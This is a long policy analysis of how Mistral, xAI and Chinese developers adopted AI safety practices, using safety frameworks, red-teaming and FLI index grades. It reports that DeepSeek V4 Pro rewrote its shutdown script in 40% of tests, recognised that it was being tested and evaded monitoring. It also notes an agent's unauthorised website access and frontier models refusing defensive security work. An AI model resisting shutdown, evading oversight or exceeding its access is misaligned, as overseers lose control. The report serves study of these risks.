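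The EU's Code of Practice is a harder case to judge. Mistral lobbied in 2023 against binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. In early July 2025 Mensch joined other European chief executives in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, and about a week later Mistral said it would sign the Code. Signing was consistent with its lobbying, because the Act bound Mistral anyway and the Code was the simplest way to comply. Refusing, as Meta did, would also have been awkward for a company that sells itself as Europe's independent alternative to American AI. Mistral has kept arguing for lighter rules, and in a 2026 policy playbook it asks Europe to simplify its regulation.

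A company can sign the Code without publishing its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the framework is part of the Code's safety chapter, which applies only to models that pose systemic risk. Signatories with such models give their framework to the Commission's AI Office, and they have to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outsiders have never seen. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index two months before the end of the one-year grace period on enforcement, which its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes as time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

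The record clearly shows that Mistral broke the Seoul pledge, which was voluntary and explicitly about publishing, but not that it broke the law.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral's most cautious release so far was its largest model, Mistral Large 4. The model very probably falls under the EU AI Act's heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which, at about a third of their peak speed, would pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk in roughly five weeks.

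Mistral gave the public access to the model on its own servers on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until the end of the month. In the meantime, it let cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities red-team a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. This is a sensible way to test an open-weight model, because its refusals may stop working once the weights are public. It was also a new step for Mistral, which had released its first model with no moderation.

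The step was smaller than it looks. The public could already use the model during the testing, so only the release of the weights waited for the red team. Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on a test of coding in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%, so at least some of the testers examined a weaker model than the one Mistral released. According to Stanciuc, the early testers, whom Mistral describes only as governments and enterprises, also asked for more control over how long the model thinks, so the preview was partly an ordinary product trial.

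When Mistral released the weights on 29 October, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it had measured for any open model. It also advertised that the model would do defensive work that its American rivals refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on one test of reproducing and repairing software flaws because they decline the task. Mistral has a fair point, since software defenders often have to show that a flaw is real before they can fix it. Still, the safety work Mistral chose to publicise was the kind its cybersecurity customers would ask about.

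Mistral's leaders have not adopted the early safety teams' view of extreme risk. In 2024 Mensch compared talk of human-level AI to talk of creating God, and said he believed in neither. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He spoke a day after OpenAI had cancelled a release on safety grounds, and in a month when one of OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government website without permission. He said that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things and that companies need systems to contain them, which Mistral supplies to its customers. He treats agents' misbehavior as an engineering problem that a careful supplier can solve, and Mistral has no plans to slow down.

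### Musk's warnings and xAI's first two years

Musk, by contrast, compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and he co-founded OpenAI a year later partly out of that fear. In March 2023 he registered xAI as a company. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Musk also had a theory of how to make AI safe. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would find humanity interesting and therefore try to preserve it. xAI still describes its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking" AI. If Musk believed his theory, it may help explain why he did not hire a team to study safety, since the theory implied that xAI's product would itself be safe.

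For almost two years after Grok's launch in November 2023, xAI published little about safety. Its first safety document, *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (xAI, 2025), was dated 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline and the opening of the Paris summit. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, released a week later. xAI (2025) reissued the draft on 20 February with the same exemption and the same promise to update it within three months.

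xAI missed its deadline for the update. Wiggers (2025) reported on 13 May, in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed the delay.

### Grok 4

On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, without a system card. The day before, Grok's account on X had posted messages praising Hitler, and xAI later blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing such a capable model with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside adviser, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but it had not published the results, so nobody outside xAI could check them.

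Six weeks later, on 20 August, xAI published its final framework and its first model card. The criticism of Grok 4 is good evidence that publishing a safety report at release was a norm by mid-2025. The criticism also seems to have prompted xAI to publish, although the EU's new duties are an equally plausible reason for the timing.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had something that most rival frameworks lacked, which was numbers. It covered malicious use and loss of control. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that threatened more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. For chemical and biological weapons, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions, on a test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats.

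xAI's limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, the honesty test that Meta also uses. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. He has a strong case. MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to lie. That is useful to know about a chatbot, but a model could do well on the test and still hide its intentions in a situation the test doesn't cover. Few models will ever exceed the limit anyway, because it allows a model to lie in almost half of the test cases.

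The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release, and that it named nobody with the authority to make that decision. A safety team would ordinarily turn a test result into a release decision.

### Sexualised images

The scandal at the turn of 2026 involved a familiar kind of misuse. X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them, and they did so on a huge scale, sometimes with pictures of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation to paying users, then restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

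xAI had ample warning. Wiggers mentioned in May 2025, in the same article that reported the missed deadline, that Grok would undress photos of women when asked. The problem was also one that any large photo or chat service would know to look for. It is hard to see how Musk's fears about superintelligence would have helped here, and they evidently didn't. An ordinary trust-and-safety team, with the authority to delay a feature, probably would have.

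At xAI, concern about extinction did not go together with care about everyday harm, so the comparison has to consider them separately. The company published a new framework on catastrophic risk on 31 December 2025, just as the undressing requests were spreading on X.

### Four documents and four dates

| xAI's document | Date | Outside event nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Draft framework | 10 February 2025 | Paris summit, the Seoul deadline, opened that day |
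| Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | EU duties had begun 18 days earlier |
| Frontier AI framework | 31 December 2025 | California's SB 53 took effect the next day |
| Revised frontier AI framework | 30 June 2026 | EU fines became possible 33 days later |

All four documents came out within five weeks of a date set by a law or summit, and two came out on the last possible day. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) takes its name from SB 53's term for the document that large developers must publish. If Musk's concern had driven the work, some of it should have come earlier, or at least when no law or summit required it.

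The changes in content also follow the law. The version of 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) uses the EU Code's vocabulary and adopts its four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It requires evaluation before public release and promises a full assessment at least once a year. It is broader than the 2025 framework, but its passages on assessing and accepting risk no longer set numerical limits. xAI says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

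xAI also describes loss-of-control scenarios in this document as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and mentions only as a hypothetical that a superintelligent system might escape its developers. Musk has spent more than a decade telling the public to take that possibility seriously. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers remarked on a similar gap in politics, where Musk personally backed the California bill SB 1047 in 2024 while xAI stayed largely silent on regulation.

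### After the merger with SpaceX

There is little public sign that xAI's merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 changed how xAI works on safety. Four months later, the institute's reviewers still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for the first time xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire. The June framework came out under xAI's own name.

The other changes in 2026 each have a likelier cause than the merger. The June framework came just ahead of European enforcement. xAI's acceptance of government testing and SpaceX's promise of an internal safety team were both agreements with the Trump administration. If SpaceX keeps its promise, it will have set up the team within three months of pledging it to the president, after more than three years in which Musk's own concern had not led to one.

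### What the pair separates

It is hard to separate the influence of early safety teams from that of the founders who hired them. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic adopted good practices because their leaders were worried about AI, and would have done so without a dedicated team. xAI is some evidence against this. Its founder, Elon Musk, had helped to start OpenAI and was at least as alarmed in public as the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet xAI adopted most practices late and under pressure. The evidence is weak, because it comes from one company with an unusual owner who was in a hurry to catch up. Musk may also have been less worried in private than he sounded.

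Mistral's case shows that signing a commitment and facing a binding law do not guarantee that a company adopts the practice. Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework and faced binding law in its home market, but by mid-2026 it had not published one. Its defenders can give three replies, some stronger than others.

One argument is that Mistral's models were further from the frontier, so they carried less risk. This is convincing for the early years, since Mistral 7B was far too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon, but it is less convincing now. A gap remains, since graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases in a blind comparison of code that Mistral reported. But Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large", and Mistral claims that Large 4 is among the best in the world at cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are one of the dangers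 that safety frameworks exist to cover.

Even a small company can write a short safety framework if it wants to. Magic, a coding start-up with about two dozen employees, published one in 2024. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses much as Mistral does, had also published one. Mistral was small too, and hired its hundredth employee only in September 2024, four months after it signed the Seoul commitments. At that size, assigning someone to write a safety policy meant having one less person building products.

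Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral responded to the institute's index by saying that the grading penalises open-weight developers. Mistral said that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the controls they need, and that it would also be risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Axios notes that the institute chose several reviewers who share its worries about extreme risks. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, but whether Mistral has published a framework doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment.

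The argument about openness also matches how Mistral writes its rules. Its terms for users do not apply to its open models, or to models that run on a customer's own computers (Mistral's *Usage Policy*). Leaving the rules to whoever runs the model is reasonable for everyday harms, because a bank knows better than Mistral what its chatbot should refuse to discuss. It doesn't work for the harms that safety frameworks address. A bank can filter its own copy of a model but has no control over copies that others have downloaded, and, as Özcan and colleagues stress, nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Only the developer can test for dangerous abilities before release. An open-weight developer can also publish a safety framework, as Meta did in February 2025 while it was still giving away its best models.

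## What did Chinese developers adopt, and when?

China regulated chatbots earlier and more strictly than Europe or the United States, so its developers have done a great deal of safety work that Mistral and xAI could skip. Nearly all of it concerns what a chatbot says. Before the public can use a model, a Chinese company has to show officials that the model will not call for the overthrow of the state, produce pornography or insult ethnic minorities. As of autumn 2026, no binding Chinese rule made the company check whether the model could resist shutdown or help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

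People call both kinds of work safety, and the Chinese word *anquan* also covers security, so a developer can easily get credit for one kind because it does the other. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates them in its scoring criteria, counting filing and approval rules towards control over deployment and scoring red-teaming and pre-release assessment under another heading. The early safety teams worked mainly on catastrophic risk, so if they made a difference, we would expect Chinese developers to have lagged in that area.

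### Control of what a chatbot says

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, about nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt models that a company uses only for research or internal work. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", take steps against discrimination, respect privacy and copyright, and correct a model that produces illegal content.

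A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means any public chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator:

1. The company tests its model against a technical standard and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the regulator's provincial office, along with its list of banned keywords and its test questions.
3. Officials put their own questions to the model, and can tell the company to fix it and try again.
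4. The regulator's national office reviews the case and adds the service to a public list.

This is formally a registration, but a company cannot legally launch a public chatbot without it, so it works much like a licence. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process had taken months. Baidu and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the first companies to receive approval, at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

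The standard behind the filing, TC260-003, is unusually concrete. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published it in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions drawn from it at random. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.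 In 2025 the document became a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November. Compliance is formally voluntary, but few companies would ignore the standard while officials judge filings by it.

These requirements amount to compulsory red-teaming, a practice on which Chinese developers were ahead of some Western ones. Mistral released its first chat model with no moderation six weeks after the Chinese rules took effect. The controls also seem to do little harm to the quality of Chinese models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that they restricted what the leading models would say without ruining their answers to open-ended questions, and that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on uncensored topics.

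Baidu and Zhipu were training chatbots with human feedback before the regulator had published even a draft of the Interim Measures. Baidu named it as one of the techniques behind Ernie Bot when it presented the chatbot in March 2023, and Zhipu said the same of ChatGLM that month. Both companies were trying to make something like ChatGPT, and OpenAI had published the method a year earlier, so product needs are enough to explain why they adopted it.

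Under later rules, in force since 1 September 2025, providers must put a visible or audible label on much AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. Unlike the standard for chatbots, the labelling standard is mandatory.

These controls are weaker for open-weight models because they rely partly on filters that check questions and answers on the company's servers. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, users watched it begin to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and then delete what it had written. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's training but not the filters. Readers outside China may welcome the loss of political censorship, but filters that protect against hacking and biological weapons are lost in the same way.

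### Promises about catastrophic risk

TC260-003 does mention catastrophic risk. It advises developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, such as AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it contains no test for any of these, so a company could pass the filing without checking for them.

The other Chinese instruments that cover these risks, up to autumn 2026, were pledges or guidance:

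| Date | Instrument | Who took part | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Z.ai, and later MiniMax and 01.AI | A published safety framework with limits on risk |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Issued by TC260 for all developers | Attention to a list of risks, including loss of control |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | 17 Chinese companies | Risk teams, red-teaming, transparency, safety research |
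| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | As for 1.0 | A fuller list of risks and countermeasures |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | As for 1.0 | More weight on loss of control |

Z.ai is the closest Chinese equivalent to Mistral. It also signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's list of companies with published frameworks includes no Chinese company, so Z.ai apparently broke the same promise to publish one. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the closest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework, but it doesn't bind any company.

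The commitments of December 2024 covered more of the industry. China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance organised them, and the signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai. The companies promised to set up risk management teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and study the safety of advanced systems. These promises overlap a good deal with those American companies made to the White House in 2023. They are weaker than the Seoul text in the most important respects, because they include no thresholds, no deadline for publishing a framework, and no commitment to stop work on a model whose risks a company cannot control.

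The national framework shows that Chinese officials were thinking about catastrophic risk well before Chinese companies published anything on it. In 2024, version 1.0 warned that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, and it also covered the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes version 3.0 as explicitly adding loss-of-control risks, which is true as a matter of emphasis. Companies therefore had official guidance on these dangers for two years, and what they published in that time is a fair measure of what guidance alone achieved.

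### The count of 857 models

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, which researches the AI and chip industries, published *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. The report counted 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for safety results the developers had published.

- At launch, 9 models had a published safety result, or about 1%.
- At any time, 31 had one, or 3.6%.
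- For 813 models, or 95%, the developer had disclosed nothing about safety.

That leaves 13 models whose developers had disclosed something that did not qualify as a result, so general assurances of safety evidently did not count. Thorbecke cites the 3.6% as the share of releases that a safety report "accompanied", but most of those 31 results came out after the models had launched.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical paper that contained little about safety. The revised version that *Nature* published in September, after peer review, included results on several public safety tests. By then, DeepSeek's app had been one of the world's best-known chatbots for eight months.

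The start-ups reported safety results for 20 of 317 models (6.3%), compared with 11 of 540 (2.0%) for the tech giants. If safety reporting depended mainly on having staff to spare, the tech giants should have had the higher rate. One plausible reason for the difference is that start-ups such as DeepSeek win attention through technical papers, which can easily include a safety table. But with only 31 results in total, a single developer's habits could account for the whole difference.

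The count probably exaggerates how little the companies did. An average of 95 models per developer must include many small variants of the same system, and even a careful company might write one report for a whole family. The count also leaves out tests whose results weren't published. Any public chatbot in China had to pass tests for its filing, but the results went to the regulator, not the public. Companies may also have tested for catastrophic risks in private. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing a source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for abilities such as self-replication and hacking. DeepSeek had not published the results.

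Still, private testing is a poor substitute for published results. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a business that downloads one has to decide which protections to add, and it can do that much better if it knows what the developer found. Private testing also does little to establish a norm, because other companies can't copy it and critics can't check it. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, researchers at rival labs protested publicly. The Chinese figures suggest that leaving out a report was normal in China and needed no excuse.

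### Tencent's system card

The largest Chinese safety document so far appeared two months after SemiAnalysis's cut-off date. Tencent, which owns WeChat, launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and promised to release the weights within days, along with system cards focused on cybersecurity and biological safety (Tencent, 2026). The weights followed on 20 November under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model commercially, together with what TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) calls a safety evaluation card.

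The 81-page card includes outside evaluations of catastrophic risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test the model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). With this release, Tencent adopted two of the practices that had been rarest among Chinese developers, safety reporting and outside testing. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card three years and eight months earlier, in March 2023.

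Like Mistral with Large 4, Tencent kept Hy4 on its own servers for a couple of weeks before releasing the weights, which left time to correct the model. Hy4 might not count as having a safety result at launch under SemiAnalysis's stricter measure, because its card had not yet been published on 4 November.

Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in training to make the model less useful for attacks. The company says the security data it did use was defensive. Limiting the data is a stronger measure for an open-weight model than training it to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing ability has to find the data and train the model on it. But hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Tencent had every reason to improve, so limiting security data can only partly limit the model's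 hacking ability.

In the same announcement, Tencent says that Hy4 is moving into the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", and that it has already improved the software for training smaller models with the same design. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is one of the main ways researchers fear people might lose control of AI. Meta's 2026 framework uses the ability to do a senior research engineer's work as a warning sign. Tencent presented its progress as a selling point, and the safeguards it highlighted were for cyberattacks and biology rather than loss of control.

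### DeepSeek's test for loss of control

DeepSeek went further on this subject by paying Concordia AI to assess its flagship model. The results appeared in late November 2026 as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms are good because a developer that pays for an evaluation can usually influence it, if only by delaying the report or asking for softer wording.

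Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro in five areas (cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and compared it with the April version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. The model could help a person find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a whole attack on a live target alone. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and could reduce the knowledge needed for some work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure.

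On loss of control, the model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. But when Concordia tested whether the model would let itself be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails (extra protections around the model), it did so in 12%.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the 40%, because Concordia reports that V4 Pro often recognised that it was in a test, especially on the shutdown test and on Agentic Misalignment, which Meta's Muse Spark passed narrowly. If recognising the test made it behave better, 40% is too low. Or it may have treated the script as an obstacle in a puzzle and removed it, in which case the figure is a poor guide to what it would do in real use. The result is still hard to dismiss because others have seen similar behaviour. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps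 in independent tests* (2026) described tests by a Chinese AI-safety group, published a month before Concordia's report, in which DeepSeek's latest model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software intended to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

When Concordia attacked V4 Pro with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and adapted them as it went, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found the built-in safeguards brittle, as Stan notes. Anyone can run V4 Pro without guardrails, so the lower scores are the relevant ones for the people most likely to misuse it.

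DeepSeek's assessment could inform customers and the next model, but it came too late to affect the decision to release this one. If "0813" in the model's name is its release date, as the comparison with "0424" suggests, people had been able to download the model for more than three months before the results appeared. By then DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1 Flash, which Tencent lists among Hy4's rivals. Meta took less than three weeks to publish its outside findings on Muse Spark, and the early-team labs usually publish at launch.

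### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

Three other companies made changes in the same season, and Thorbecke's column gives each a sentence.

Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke, who does not say how or by how much. If the cut was real, it is one of the more costly steps any comparison lab has taken, because software companies are among the main buyers of these models and some want help finding flaws in their own code. Mistral made the opposite choice with Large 4.

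Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages. Its co-founder Tang Jie has also said that recursive self-improvement will need international cooperation to keep the world safe, which is much closer to how the early safety teams talk than anything from Mistral. But more than two years after promising a framework, Z.ai still had not published one. Staged release also has a business use. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and needs revenue, and while it holds back the weights, anyone who wants the model has to pay Z.ai for access.

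Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Thorbecke counts the closed model as a sign that the company is taking safety more seriously, but this gives the company too much credit. Alibaba had already offered Qwen2.5-Max only through its own service in January 2025, and Qwen3-Max that September, and nobody presented either decision as a safety measure at the time. A company that sells cloud computing has an obvious reason to give away good models and charge for the best one. The guardrails are better evidence, although they also have a precedent. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a free model for screening inputs and outputs, almost two years after Meta released the similar Llama Guard.

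### Why autumn 2026?

The simplest explanation is that Chinese models became more capable. For most of the period that SemiAnalysis covered, they were too weak to add much to what a determined attacker could already do, and testing them for help with weapons would have been a formality. That was no longer true in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Tang Jie predicted in June that by the end of the year China would have a model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is known for its hacking ability. Developers have no reason to reduce an ability their models lack, so it fits this explanation that Moonshot and Tencent both concentrated on cyberattacks, where models had improved fastest.

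Capability can't fully explain disclosure, though, because disclosure didn't rise steadily along with it. Chinese models were already close behind American ones in 2025, but nearly all of them came out without safety results. Capability also explains private testing better than it explains an 81-page public document, which a company writes for others to read.

Chinese officials are one likely audience for this safety work. On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would hurt companies that have built their reputations abroad by giving away weights, and a developer that can point to outside tests and reduced hacking ability has a better case for being allowed to continue. Meta was in a similar position in 2024, when it ran its weapons studies while American officials debated open weights.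 Version 3.0 of China's national framework came out two months after the Reuters report, followed by news that the government was planning a law to cover the whole life cycle of AI.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes how China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in September, shortly before Xi Jinping said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. A Chinese company that heard both statements would conclude that it should keep building and be able to show that its models obey. The documents of November 2026 roughly follow that approach, and none of them commits a company to delaying a model or stopping its development.

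Foreign pressure seems to have influenced the form of the documents more than the decision to write them. Concordia called its report a systemic risk assessment, and "systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term. The report's five areas match the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, except that it counts chemical and biological weapons separately and leaves out nuclear and radiological ones. DeepSeek has not signed the Code, but the Act still covers its models in Europe, and fines had become possible in August. The European Commission's AI Office had also chosen Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what outside evaluators should have to prove. The format may have been Concordia's idea rather than DeepSeek's.

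American criticism had been going on for longer, with less to show for it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models. Concordia's finding that the August 2026 version was much safer than the one from April suggests that DeepSeek did improve, but the improvement came long after the criticism. (How much Chinese developers learned directly from American labs, through staff, papers or the outputs of American models, is a separate matter from who was pressing them.)

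Pressure from officials therefore best explains the timing, and the models' capability best explains why cyberattacks were the first target. Commercial interest explains Alibaba's closed model and perhaps part of Z.ai's delay, but not why Tencent would pay outsiders to look for dangers in a model it was about to give away. Conviction inside the companies may also have mattered, since people who build strong models can become worried by what they see. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has reported that the basic ingredients of losing control are already measurable in five leading open-weight models. But if conviction had been enough, at least one of the 17 companies that made promises in December 2024 would probably have published something comparable before 2026.

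The planned law may make these voluntary steps mandatory, though perhaps not soon, since the State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. Officials have not said whether the new law would require tests for dangerous abilities. They could require such tests without the law, because the filing system already lets them refuse a chatbot and the technical standard already lists the risks. But filing applies to services for the Chinese public, so a rule enforced only through it would not cover weights that people download abroad.

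## How far apart are the two groups today?

The broadest outside measurement is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Its summer 2026 edition ranks every early-team lab above every comparison lab. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside researchers then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), each grading the domains they knew best. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

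| Developer | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | – |

The early-team labs average 2.32 points and the comparison labs 0.75. But Meta's score is closer to Google DeepMind's (0.69 points higher) than to Mistral's (0.99 points lower). Small differences, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba, are not meaningful. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

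### Where the gap is widest

The last column of this table shows the early-team labs' average minus the comparison labs' average, with the letter grades converted back into points. The gaps are approximate because the letters are rounded.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Best of the other five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | 2.0 |
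| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | 2.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | D- | 1.9 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | 1.7 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | 1.2 |

Risk assessment covers the tests that companies ran on their current flagship models, not the tests they promised. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed because the reviewers found almost nothing to assess. The leading companies also had gaps. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model, as Meta did for Llama 3, and OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

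In the next two domains, much depends on what a company publishes. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a public whistleblower policy, and only Anthropic publishes both its chatbot's standing instructions and a description of how the model should behave.

The gap is narrowest on existential safety, which concerns whether a company could keep control of systems at least as capable as people, because no company does well on it. OpenAI and DeepMind hired researchers to study this problem in 2016, but ten years later reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for it. The top three scored above the rest for their published research and their support for outside researchers. A D+ is a poor result for a lab with a decade of work on the problem, though it may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

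In the current harms domain, which covers benchmark results, safety incidents and military use, Z.ai and Alibaba scored within one grade step of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reviewers marked OpenAI and Google down over lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to suicides. Meta received a D- for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding, and xAI failed because of Grok's sexualised images.

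### Changes since 2025

The five comparison labs in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, averaged 1.08 points. The same five averaged 0.84 in the following summer's edition. The early-team labs' scores barely changed, so the gap grew by about 0.2 points in seven months, even though Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

Some of this may come from changes to the index. The panel went from eight reviewers to seven, one of them new. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI did not return its survey. These changes cannot explain the lower grades in risk assessment, though, where the six indicators stayed the same. Z.ai fell from D+ to F, and DeepSeek and Alibaba from D to F. Anthropic and OpenAI also fell, from B to C+. The grades most likely fell because reviewers expected more testing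 as the models became more capable, which would hurt the companies that had published least.

### Promises and paperwork

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Meta 20. The average company met 16.

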